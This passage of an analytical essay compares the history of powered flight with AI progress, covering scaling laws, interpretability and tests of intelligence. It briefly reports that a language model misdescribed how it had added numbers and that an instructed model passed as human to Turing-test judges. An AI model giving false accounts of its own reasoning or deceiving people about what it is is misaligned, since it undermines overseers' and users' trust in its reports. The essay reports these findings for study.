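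This doesn't mean the Flyer outdid birds in general, because birds keep power in reserve for taking off and climbing, while the Flyer started from a rail into a strong wind and stayed near the ground. But the subscriber's minimum was wrong, because the power a machine needs also depends on its wings and propellers. The Wrights calculated that their propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. With propellers that inefficient, the Flyer would have needed about 16 horsepower for the same thrust, about the most its engine ever gave.

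A weak engine does not explain Langley's failure. According to Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodrome*, his machine weighed 750 pounds with its pilot, the same as the Flyer with one of the Wrights aboard. Langley had more than four times the power. His engine also ran for up to ten hours, whereas the first version, by the New York engineer Stephen Balzer, had lasted only minutes. That answers the editor's worry in 1853 about keeping the power up.

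Langley's Aerodrome slid into the river on 7 October. On 8 December, its back wings folded up and its tail crumpled as it left the catapult, according to *Rebuilding a Reputation*. Manly, in his preface to *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight, Parts I and II* (Langley and Manly), called these "accidents in launching", and Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* reports that the machine fouled its launcher both times. *Langley Aerodrome A* puts more of the blame on the design. Langley had great success with small unpiloted models and simply enlarged them, although their structure, aerodynamics and controls did not suit a full-size machine.

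The structural part of this explanation is easy to check. Langley's quarter-size model flew in August 1903. An exact copy four times as long would weigh 64 times as much, but its spars would have only 16 times the cross-section, so the stress in them would be four times as high. Monash University similarly criticizes Langley for giving too much time to propulsion and too little to the added stresses.

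Neither of Langley's attempts reached steady flight, so his failure doesn't show that a lack of control held him back. A faulty launcher or a weak frame would have been enough to cause it. His failure does show that a machine can have an engine far better than muscle and still not fly. Control would probably have been the next problem. In 1914, during a dispute over who had flown first, pilots got a modified Aerodrome into the air for no more than five seconds on 35 horsepower, and even with an 80-horsepower engine they could make only limited turns.

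Maxim's machine is better evidence for the importance of control. Wilbur Wright described an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, that had lifted itself and kept up a speed of 30 to 40 miles per hour but failed because nobody could balance and steer it. His published text dates this to 1884, which must be a misprint, because he adds that nearly eight years had passed. Maxim had enough power to lift his machine in 1894, but rails kept it balanced. Langley pointed out that a machine pressing up against an overhead track does not prove real flight, because the track keeps it level and at the right angle.

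### Whether surplus power can replace control

Kokotajlo would answer that the engines were still only barely good enough. He argues that even without the Wrights' insights, people would have flown once engines were a hundred times more powerful for their weight. But the U-shaped craft he used as an example relied on low-slung weight for balance, a mistake rocket engineers call the pendulum rocket fallacy. He later called the mistake embarrassing because it made the example contradict the point it was supposed to illustrate.

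Some early experimenters made a natural mistake in trying to keep their machines stable. Wright and Wright describe designers who put the centre of gravity far below the wings, expecting the weight to settle at the lowest point. The weight did tend to return there, but it swung past like a pendulum, and the swinging destroyed the machine's stability.

A rough calculation shows why a stronger engine would not have saved Kokotajlo's craft. Suppose that the thrust passes one centimetre to the side of the centre of gravity. While the craft hovers, its thrust equals its weight, so it begins to turn with an angular acceleration of

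g × d / k<sup>2</sup>

where g is the acceleration of gravity, d is the one-centimetre error and k measures how far the craft's mass is spread out from its centre. If k is two metres, the acceleration is about 0.025 radians per second squared, and the craft tips through 45 degrees in eight seconds. The engine's maximum power doesn't appear in the formula. With an engine a hundred times stronger, the craft would tip over just as fast at a lower throttle.

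Surplus power did help the Wrights in another way. They had designed the Flyer to weigh 600 pounds with an eight-horsepower engine, and when the engine turned out to be stronger, they added 150 pounds, partly to strengthen the wings. This is the kind of substitution Kokotajlo has in mind. Langley could have added much more weight. At the Flyer's weight per horsepower, his engine could have lifted about 3,300 pounds, given large enough wings. That would have allowed a much stronger frame, but he would have had to know that his frame was weak.

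A better engine might also help people learn control by letting them practise in the air for longer. Wilbur Wright thought lack of practice was the main reason the problem had gone unsolved. But he and Orville practised without an engine. They hoped at first to hover in a steady wind for hours, but in 1900 they managed only about two minutes of gliding in total. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly a thousand glides. Someone could in principle have done the same decades earlier, when every engine was far too heavy for flight.

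Lighter engines may have helped indirectly, by making flight look worth working on. Chanute said in 1901 that engineers who looked into flight used to conclude quickly that no engine was light enough, but that this had changed. The Wrights also remembered 1885 to 1900 as a time of unusual activity. If progress with engines attracted people who then worked on the other problems, that would be a good reason to expect the missing insights soon after engines became light enough. But this explanation fits poorly with the people who did most for control. Lilienthal relied on gravity instead of an engine, and the Wrights took up gliding as a sport after reading about his death.

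### A necessary condition and a rough date

Powered flight required a light engine. At the 60 pounds per horsepower that Chanute found in 1890, a 12-horsepower engine like the Flyer's would have weighed 720 pounds, leaving 30 pounds for the wings, frame and pilot. Until about 1890, then, engines held flight back, and no skill at control could have made up for their weight. By 1894 Maxim and Hargrave had engines that were lighter for their power than the Wrights' would be, and from then on the main obstacle was a lack of design insight.

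But Maxim and Langley found that matching bird muscle was not enough, and if Anders's figure is the right one, it was not strictly necessary either. An aeroplane needs enough power for its own weight, wings and propellers, and that amount is only loosely related to the power a bird has.

The ratio was a good rough guide to the date of powered flight. The first flights came about nine years after Maxim's engine reached Anders's figure for muscle. A practical aeroplane took about eleven years, because the Flyer's successors sometimes rolled over in turns until the Wrights found a fix in September 1905. That is longer than Shorty's "few years" but close enough to be useful to someone forecasting in 1880, when most scientists would not have offered a date.

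Kokotajlo's claim that insight didn't affect the decade in which powered flight arrived is plausible too, at least if it means that others would have flown soon without the Wrights. Langley and Manly report that in August 1907 a French aviator flew nearly 500 feet in a machine of essentially Langley's design. Chanute had described the Wrights' gliders in Paris in 1903, but the French might well have flown by about 1910 without that help. Earlier insight could still have brought the date forward. If someone had worked out control and propellers in the 1880s, the engines of 1894 would have been good enough for flight.

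The delay after 1894 was short because the missing insight took little time or money to find. The Wrights found most of it in a few years, using income from their bicycle business, which Hobbs puts at no more than about $3,000 a year, and they built their engine in about two months. Nobody could have predicted from a graph of engine performance that the rest of the problem would be so easy.

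## Whether intelligence needs a simple theory, as flight had

The Wrights needed only a few years to find what was missing, partly because the physics of their problem was simple. Critics of the comparison with AI object that intelligence may have no such simple laws, in which case engineers who leave out a feature of the brain are guessing that it doesn't matter.

In his 1960 paper, Armer granted that inventors had wasted much effort on flapping machines. He thought people learned to fly because they came to understand lift, if imperfectly at first, and he expected natural laws to govern thinking too. The critics can accept all of this, but they doubt that the laws of thinking are as simple as the law of lift, or that anyone will know them soon.

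The neuroscientist David Marr put the case for theory in terms of birds. In his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". The structure of feathers makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. Marr wanted researchers to understand any information-processing machine at three levels:

- what it computes, and why that suits the task
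- the procedure it follows, and how it represents the information
- the physical parts that carry out the procedure

A person and a cash register may add using the same procedure but very different parts. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays noughts and crosses. Because the levels are only loosely connected, a machine could do a brain's job without a brain's parts, which supports the engineering-precedent argument.

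But Marr thought the top level mattered most, and he complained that early AI researchers had neglected it. They treated a program that did a task as a theory of the task, and often the only way to tell whether it could handle a new case was to run it. That is still a fair description of language models. However, Marr was writing about understanding perception, and people sometimes build things before they understand them. The Wrights, for example, had less theory than the objection suggests.

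### What the Wrights could calculate

A wing of area S, moving at speed v through air of density ρ, meets a mass of air each second that is proportional to ρ × v × S. It pushes that air downward at a speed proportional to v. Force is momentum per second, so lift grows with ρ × v<sup>2</sup> × S. The modern equation is

L = ½ × ρ × v<sup>2</sup> × S × C<sub>L</sub>

where the lift coefficient C<sub>L</sub> is a plain number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air.

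On its first flight the Wright Flyer weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, or 3,340 newtons. It had 510 square feet (47.4 square metres) of wing and moved through the air at about 31 miles per hour (13.7 metres per second), most of which was headwind. If the cold air had a density of 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre, then to stay up the wings needed

C<sub>L</sub> = 3,340 / (½ × 1.25 × 13.7<sup>2</sup> × 47.4) ≈ 0.6

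A gently curved wing can do this at a modest angle. Air moves around a wing in very complicated ways, but for this purpose an engineer can measure one number and ignore the rest.

The Wrights used an older form of the equation, with a constant named after the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. The usual value was 0.005, in pounds per square foot at one mile per hour, but the brothers got about 0.0033 from their own gliders. With the old value, they would have calculated that the Flyer needed only 337 square feet of wing. Engineers had the right form of the law for more than a century, but their constant was about 50 per cent too high.

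The Wright brothers measured the coefficients for different wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built in 1901, where they tested up to two hundred small model wings. They found that long, narrow wings worked better than short, broad ones, and they made the wings of their 1902 glider about twice as long for their width as those of the 1901 glider. In 1918 and 1919, the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl published the theory that explains why longer, narrower wings work better. Air spilling around the wing tips adds a drag coefficient of at least C<sub>L</sub><sup>2</sup>/(πA), where C<sub>L</sub> is the lift coefficient and A is the wing's length divided by its width. Doubling A halves this minimum for the same lift coefficient.

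The theory of why a wing produces lift was just as new, and the Wrights didn't use it. Wilhelm Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski in 1906 showed that the lift on each metre of wing is ρ × v × Γ, where ρ is the density of the air, v is the wing's speed through it, and Γ, the circulation, measures the net flow of air around the wing. The Wrights also didn't use Prandtl's 1904 explanation of how a thin layer of slowed air next to a surface affects drag.

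The Wright brothers flew with a short formula, a table of measurements and a way to make more measurements. Some flying machines needed even less. The Montgolfier brothers thought that smoke, rather than hot air, lifted the balloons they launched in 1783. But a balloon is much easier to get right than an aeroplane, and most inventors who guessed at the shape of a wing failed. The objection is therefore better stated as the claim that building intelligence requires some equivalent of the Wrights' formula and wind tunnel, since even they had no complete theory.

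### Yudkowsky's warning

In *Failure by Analogy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used the Wright brothers to argue against people who expected brain-like networks to produce intelligence. The brothers had looked at birds, but they used calculations, not their machine's likeness to a bird, to predict that it would fly. It would have flown just as high if no bird had ever existed. Yudkowsky thought that the artificial networks of the time resembled brains about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains may work well because natural selection improved them for so long, and that neurons may just be the material that was available.

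Yudkowsky then imagined someone who counts the signals in a human brain, buys a computer that performs as many operations per second, and expects intelligence to emerge. This person could not explain, without mentioning the brain, why 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second should be the right amount. But the Wrights could have explained to someone who had never seen a bird what flying was and how wings would produce it. Kokotajlo's human-lifetime milestone also fails this test, because its network size and training time are both based on humans.

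That is a good reason not to be confident that the milestone is in the right place. Large networks could still work, though, because a weak argument from resemblance can have a true conclusion.

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in another essay that December. According to the summary reproduced in MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, trying to create an intelligence without understanding what intelligence is "is a common failure mode", and real progress requires that understanding. As a prediction about what AI would be able to do, this has held up badly. The developers of language models never settled what intelligence is. They could measure how well a network predicted text, change its design and measure again, much as aircraft designers use a wind tunnel. Yudkowsky was also worried that a system nobody understands would be hard to make safe, and the success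 of these networks doesn't resolve that worry.

Brooks would say that such a method can only improve the kind of machine engineers already have, and that a wind tunnel would not have led anyone to the rockets in his Moon analogy. This reply, like the analogy, assumes that human-level intelligence needs different principles from those of existing machines.

### A system that no mathematics can model

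The most extreme form of the objection says that an adequate theory of the brain is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book published in 2023, argue as follows:

1. A general AI must have intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
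4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore general AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they deny that anyone can use those laws to calculate what it will do. They compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine and think even a machine with the general abilities of a crow is impossible.

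Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) explains the technical sense in which the book uses "complex". Averages do not describe a complex system properly, and its behaviour depends partly on its distant past. A neural network learns from samples, so if the system keeps behaving in new ways, old samples will not represent what it does next. In the book's favour, the anonymous reviewer adds that the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and biologists have mapped all of their connections, but in 2023 they still couldn't model the worm's behaviour.

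Rapaport's objection that Landgrebe and Smith rule out only known mathematics applies to the fourth step. They cite the halting problem as an example of real mathematical impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because anyone who had such a program could use it to build another that did the opposite of whatever the first predicted. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. It offers evidence that existing methods fail, along with the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that nobody will ever find better ones.

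Rapaport also doubts that the model has to be as good as the third step requires. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport would compare the cars with human drivers, who have accidents. People get by with incomplete and partly wrong ideas of the world, and he thinks leaving things out may be necessary for acting at all. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which tracking every atom of gas would give a balloonist far more information, but the information would be useless for flying.

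The same point applies to flight through turbulence, which Landgrebe and Smith call one of the simplest kinds of complex system. The Wrights could not predict the path of a single eddy, but they needed only the average force on the wing, which they could measure.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that an aeroplane doesn't have to reproduce turbulence, whereas a general AI would have to reproduce the brain. Their argument would then depend on its second step, that emulating the brain is the only way to build a general AI. They reject the alternatives elsewhere in the book, but the brain's complexity doesn't show that emulation is necessary. A living bird is also a complex system by their definition, and people learned to fly without emulating one.

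Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language were easier to test. They treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general AI. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they say it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. Language models now hold long conversations about almost anything. Landgrebe and Smith could still deny that this amounts to mastery, but their claim about the data is hard to maintain. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer observed that people build things they do not understand "all the time". The reviewer also suggested that the brain's complexity is a better argument against formal guarantees of AI safety than against AI.

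### What training produces

Machine-learning researchers can answer the demand for a theory by noting that a short training rule can produce billions of weights that nobody set by hand.

In a few small cases, researchers have worked out what the weights do. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network had learned to turn each number into waves of several frequencies and combine them with identities such as

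cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

This method emerged from a training rule that only adjusted the weights to reduce the error; nobody had put any trigonometry into the program.

Training can also produce features that resemble those of a brain. Marr argued that we can understand the shapes of cells' receptive fields, the patches of an image to which they respond, only through a mathematical theory of vision. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of about 60 million weights, later known as AlexNet, to classify photographs. Many units in its first layer came to detect edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The researchers had not specified edge detectors, but they had chosen a layout, partly inspired by the visual system, that applies the same small filters across the whole image.

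So these engineers produced a complex machine without having to design its complexity. This weakens the version of the brain-complexity argument that assumes someone has to discover each of the brain's mechanisms and build it by hand. It doesn't show that a simple machine can be intelligent, and a trained network may need as many mechanisms as the brain.

Some of the complexity in trained networks is unnecessary. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han and colleagues (2015) removed the weakest connections from AlexNet and retrained what was left, cutting the network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. Nearly nine-tenths of the weights were therefore unnecessary once the network had learned the task, though 6.7 million is still far more than anyone could set by hand.

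A better reply for the pessimist is that language models learn from text that human brains produced, so training may copy some of the brain's complexity. Aeroplanes took nothing comparable from birds. If language models get most of their ability this way, they are weak evidence that engineers could have reached that ability independently of nature.

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows that human examples are not always necessary. It learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules. But a computer can simulate a board game perfectly and determine the winner at once, which is rarely possible for the tasks people want a general AI to do. For most purposes, engineers have relied on what people already knew, a shortcut that aviation never had. So the brain's complexity may matter less for timelines than how much people have written down.

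### How much design fits in a genome

Living brains also develop from compact instructions, and in 2010 Kurzweil and Myers argued about what this implies. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, reproduces Kurzweil's arithmetic from a press report:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion base pairs |
| At two bits per base pair | 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes |
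| After removing redundancy and compressing | about 50 million bytes |
| Half of that for the brain | 25 million bytes |
| As a computer program | about a million lines |

Kurzweil concluded that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed with that figure.

Myers replied that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not the brain's design. The brain emerges as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his two examples was RHEB, a brain protein with only 184 amino acids, which he estimated would take about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. But biologists needed experiments to learn what RHEB does, because that depends on the other proteins it works with. A programmer who started from the genome would have to simulate all of development.

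Kurzweil answered that he had not proposed to build a brain by decoding the genome. He was using its size to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In his second reply, on Freethought Blogs, Myers argued that the information in a seed can't be treated as a limit on everything that grows from it. He added that nobody can work out the size of Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel processor, and that a perfect copy of the processor would not include any software.

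Despite their tone, both men thought that the genome does not list the brain's wiring. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil also describes the genome as a set of processes that start with randomness and then organise themselves. He estimates that listing the brain's connections would take a million times more information than the genome holds, which is close to the ratio Zador's figures give.

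The disagreement is clearer if one asks where the information in an adult brain can come from:

information in the brain ≤ genome + rest of the egg and womb + experience + chance

Kurzweil's figure limits only the first term. Myers was right that the total can be enormously larger and that a person's memories and skills are not in the genome. Kurzweil was right that evolution can't have passed on trillions of lines of separate instructions through the genome.

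But even if the genome amounts to a million lines of code, a computer program that did the same job might not be a million lines long. The genome needs no instructions for folding proteins or moving molecules, because chemistry does both. A programmer would have to simulate that chemistry, which might take only a short program but would take impractically long to run, or find a substitute for it.

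Myers called protein folding an essential first step that nobody had solved. Ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most single proteins with high accuracy. It learned from a large database of known structures, without a simple theory of folding. Myers also predicted that by 2020 no computer would work out all the functions of an unknown protein from its sequence. He was right, since a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything it does.

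A short program can also be very hard to find. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, so there are 2<sup>200,000,000</sup> possible programs of that length. Many of them might produce a working mind, but we can't tell from the count how long it would take to find one. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) sensibly separates the brain's complexity from the question of when it will be reverse-engineered, and Kurzweil's arithmetic applies only to the complexity.

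The same accounting is exact for an artificial network. If the starting weights come from a known sequence of random numbers and the computer repeats every step identically, then the training program, the data and that sequence determine the trained weights. The program is like the processor in Myers's comparison, and most of what a language model can do comes from the text. Myers complained that nobody could buy the human operating system on a disc. Developers couldn't either, but they found a lot of its output in published text.

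A network also starts with much less information than a brain. Karpathy's complete 200-line program takes up perhaps eight thousand bytes, while Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 25 million, roughly three thousand times as much. Some of the brain's bytes probably encode useful assumptions about objects, other animals and what is worth learning, which a network has to get from data or do without. That may be one reason language models are trained on so much more text than people read. If so, the brain's complexity affects how much training a network needs more than whether training can work.

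### Scaling laws

The closest thing AI has to the Wrights' formula is a scaling law, an equation that predicts a network's error from its size and the amount of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the error of language models falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computation. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this equation to more than 400 training runs:

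loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the token that came next. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect network.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. The equation gives

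loss ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93

That is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Doubling the number of weights would shrink the middle term by 21 per cent and lower the total by less than 0.02.

Like the lift equation, scaling laws let engineers test small models and predict how a large one will perform before they pay for it. Engineers can also change the design and see whether the loss falls faster. The 2026 work on networks of leaky-memory neurons tests a feature of the brain this way, by varying how complex each neuron is. Such measurements give engineers some evidence about which features they can leave out.

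A scaling law is still not a theory of intelligence. The lift equation predicts what inventors wanted, a force big enough to hold up the machine. A scaling law predicts the average error on the next token, but people want systems that can do research or run a business. Two networks with the same loss can differ in what they can do, and the law doesn't predict which abilities will appear at a loss of 1.8 or explain why predicting text should produce any ability to reason.

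The scaling law's constants are also less certain than they look. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs and found that the published equation fitted it poorly. Their own fit raised the constant for unpredictable text from 1.69 to about 1.82. Smeaton's coefficient was wrong for longer, and by more, but the Wrights could correct it with a few measurements on a glider, whereas nobody can measure the loss of a perfect network. The constants also change with the training text and the network's design, so a scaling law can't rule out a better design or show that the present one will be good enough.

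Some researchers are trying to explain why scaling laws hold. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, started from the fact that a language model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another. If their directions are roughly random in a space of m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, so doubling m should halve the error from interference. The losses of several families of openly available models fell at close to this rate. This explains part of a scaling law from a simple cause, much as Prandtl explained why long wings work better. It accounts for the amount of error, but not for what a network has learned when the error is low.

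### Inside trained language models

Other researchers study what particular networks compute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku took to produce some of its answers. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, followed which features influenced which others, and altered features in the original model to check their findings.

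When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, it answered Sacramento. When it wrote rhyming verse, it often activated candidate words for the end of a line before beginning the line. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. But when asked how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

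These are real mechanisms, and some are easy to follow once found. But there seem to be a great many, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They compare their work with biology because evolution, like training, is a simple process that produces intricate results.

So far, the evidence from inside these models fits the critics' picture of intelligence as a collection of many mechanisms better than it fits a single compact law. It fits the critics' forecast less well, because training found those mechanisms without anyone having to list them first. The lack of a theory would start to matter for timelines if larger networks stopped improving at something important. When a glider had too little lift, the Wrights could work out whether to change its speed, wing area or wing shape. AI developers facing such a stall would have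 to find the missing piece by experiment, and there are a great many candidates in the brain.

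## Whether success at intelligence can be measured as flight can

People can find a missing piece by experiment only if they can tell which results are better. Some critics think aircraft designers could do this but AI developers can't, because designers could see whether a machine stayed in the air, while there is no agreed test for intelligence.

### What counted as a flight

The Wright brothers made four flights on 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina:

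| Pilot | Distance over the ground | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Orville | 120 feet | 12 seconds |
| Wilbur | about 175 feet | about 12 seconds |
| Orville | about 200 feet | about 15 seconds |
| Wilbur | 852 feet | 59 seconds |

The Wright brothers flew into a strong wind, so they travelled farther through the air than over the ground, but their first flight was still shorter than the wingspan of a 747. The French engineer Clément Ader had gone farther in 1890, when his steam-powered machine hopped about 50 metres just above the grass. Historians usually leave Ader out because he could neither steer nor keep going. Orville later listed what he thought a true flight required: the machine had to carry a person, raise itself by its own power, keep up its speed, and land at a point as high as its starting point. These conditions are sensible, but he published them ten years after he had met them.

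The Smithsonian Institution disputed the Wrights' priority for decades. In 1914 it let Glenn Curtiss, whom the Wrights had sued over their patent, modify and test Langley's Aerodrome. The Smithsonian then exhibited the machine as the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of" sustained free flight, though nobody claimed that it had flown in 1903. Orville objected that Curtiss had changed too much for his tests to show anything about the original, and in 1928 he sent the Flyer to the Science Museum in London. In 1942 the Smithsonian published a list of the changes and withdrew its claim. The Flyer went on display in Washington in 1948, under a contract that lets the Wright heirs take it back if the Smithsonian ever credits an earlier aircraft with powered, controlled flight.

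Between Curtiss's tests and the Smithsonian's retraction, aircraft designers went from fabric-covered biplanes to the first jets. They didn't need to know who had flown first, because they could measure many other things, such as distance and duration. In October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew about 24 miles in 38 minutes, and in 1908 Henri Farman won a prize for flying a one-kilometre circuit.

A designer also learns little from whether a machine stays in the air. After Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac twice, people argued about whether the launcher was to blame. The Wrights learned more about wings by testing models in a wind tunnel.

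In his 1960 paper, Armer described both achievements better by treating flying as a continuum with many dimensions, and thinking as another. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how far an aeroplane goes, how fast, with what load and how well it turns than to ask whether a 120-foot hop is really flight. There is likewise little point in asking whether a machine really thinks. A machine can also be ahead in some dimensions and behind in others, as aeroplanes are compared with birds.

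Flight can be measured in feet, seconds and pounds, and people broadly agree on which measurements matter. They have no such agreement about thinking, and most of what they might measure has no units. Flight was therefore easier to measure than intelligence, more because it had these separate quantities than because there was a clear line between flying and not flying.

### Tests that judges or mathematicians devised

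Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. Hayes and Ford objected that this experiment is designed to find no difference between the two. If the judge notices no difference, there may be none, or a cleverer judge might have found one by asking better questions.

The Turing test has no stable end point, because judges keep learning what to look for. At the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's idea, judges spotted many of the programs as soon as the programs resembled Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s. Some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs.

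The more serious problem for engineers is that the test does not measure partial progress. Suppose a program gives itself away in half of its replies, and its developers reduce that to one in ten. Despite this large improvement, the program still has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through a conversation of twenty replies without a slip. An equivalent test for flying machines would be whether an observer could tell them from birds, and Hayes and Ford pointed out that no aircraft will ever pass it.

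Researchers can reduce this problem by running many conversations and reporting a percentage. Jones and Bergen did this with five-minute conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Without that instruction, the figure was 36 per cent. GPT-4o scored 21 per cent, slightly below Eliza's 23, although it is a far more capable program. The percentages mostly reflect how well a program pretends to be a person, as Hayes and Ford expected when they wrote that passing requires "an artificial con artist".

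Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove people from the definition altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined an agent's intelligence as its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that gives it rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

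The formula applies equally to a person, a crow or a computer, and it counts partial success. But nobody can calculate it, because that would require adding up infinitely many environments and finding the shortest program for each. Finding the shortest program means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and Turing's result on the halting problem means that no general method can tell which ones will never produce anything.

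The lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages can lengthen or shorten each program by up to some fixed number of bits, and a 20-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the resulting scores are entirely subjective. Researchers have approximated the measure by testing simple agents on random short programs, but it gives little help in designing a language model.

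### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that skill was the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any amount of skill at a particular task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly,

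intelligence ∝ (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. The full definition uses program lengths much as Legg and Hutter's does, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

By this standard, a language model that needs ten thousand times as many words as a child is not very intelligent, however well it writes. The definition therefore suits pessimists who think machines lack data efficiency. But a company that wants software written may not care how much text the model was trained on, provided the text is available.

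Chollet also published a practical test, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent. It reached 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation, a clear case of computation making up for a lack of efficiency.

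Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, when leading models scored in the low single digits. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent on it in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a person. People could solve all the games, while leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch.

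These tests measure partial progress, which the Turing test does badly, but they don't have a stable end point either. Each new version shows something that people still do much more easily than machines. Passing an older version shows that developers have dealt with some of those things, but nobody can say how many are left.

### A signal to train on

Engineers can do without a definition of intelligence if they have a number that is cheap to calculate and usually improves when the system does. Gradient descent requires such a number. For language models, it is the prediction loss in the scaling laws, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text. Perplexity is the same information on another scale:

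perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

Suppose a text continues with four tokens, to which a model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The loss is

(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08 + 1.39) / 4 ≈ 1.39

and the perplexity is e<sup>1.39</sup> ≈ 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the four a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Every token supplies some evidence of progress, so developers don't have to wait for a model that fools a judge.

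OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), thinks one can learn a great deal about intelligence from perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that most AI methods use abilities that come from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers, and published OpenAI's own figures. He also wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better, though Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that he did not say where the first limit should be.

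OpenAI reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the last model, which looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability.

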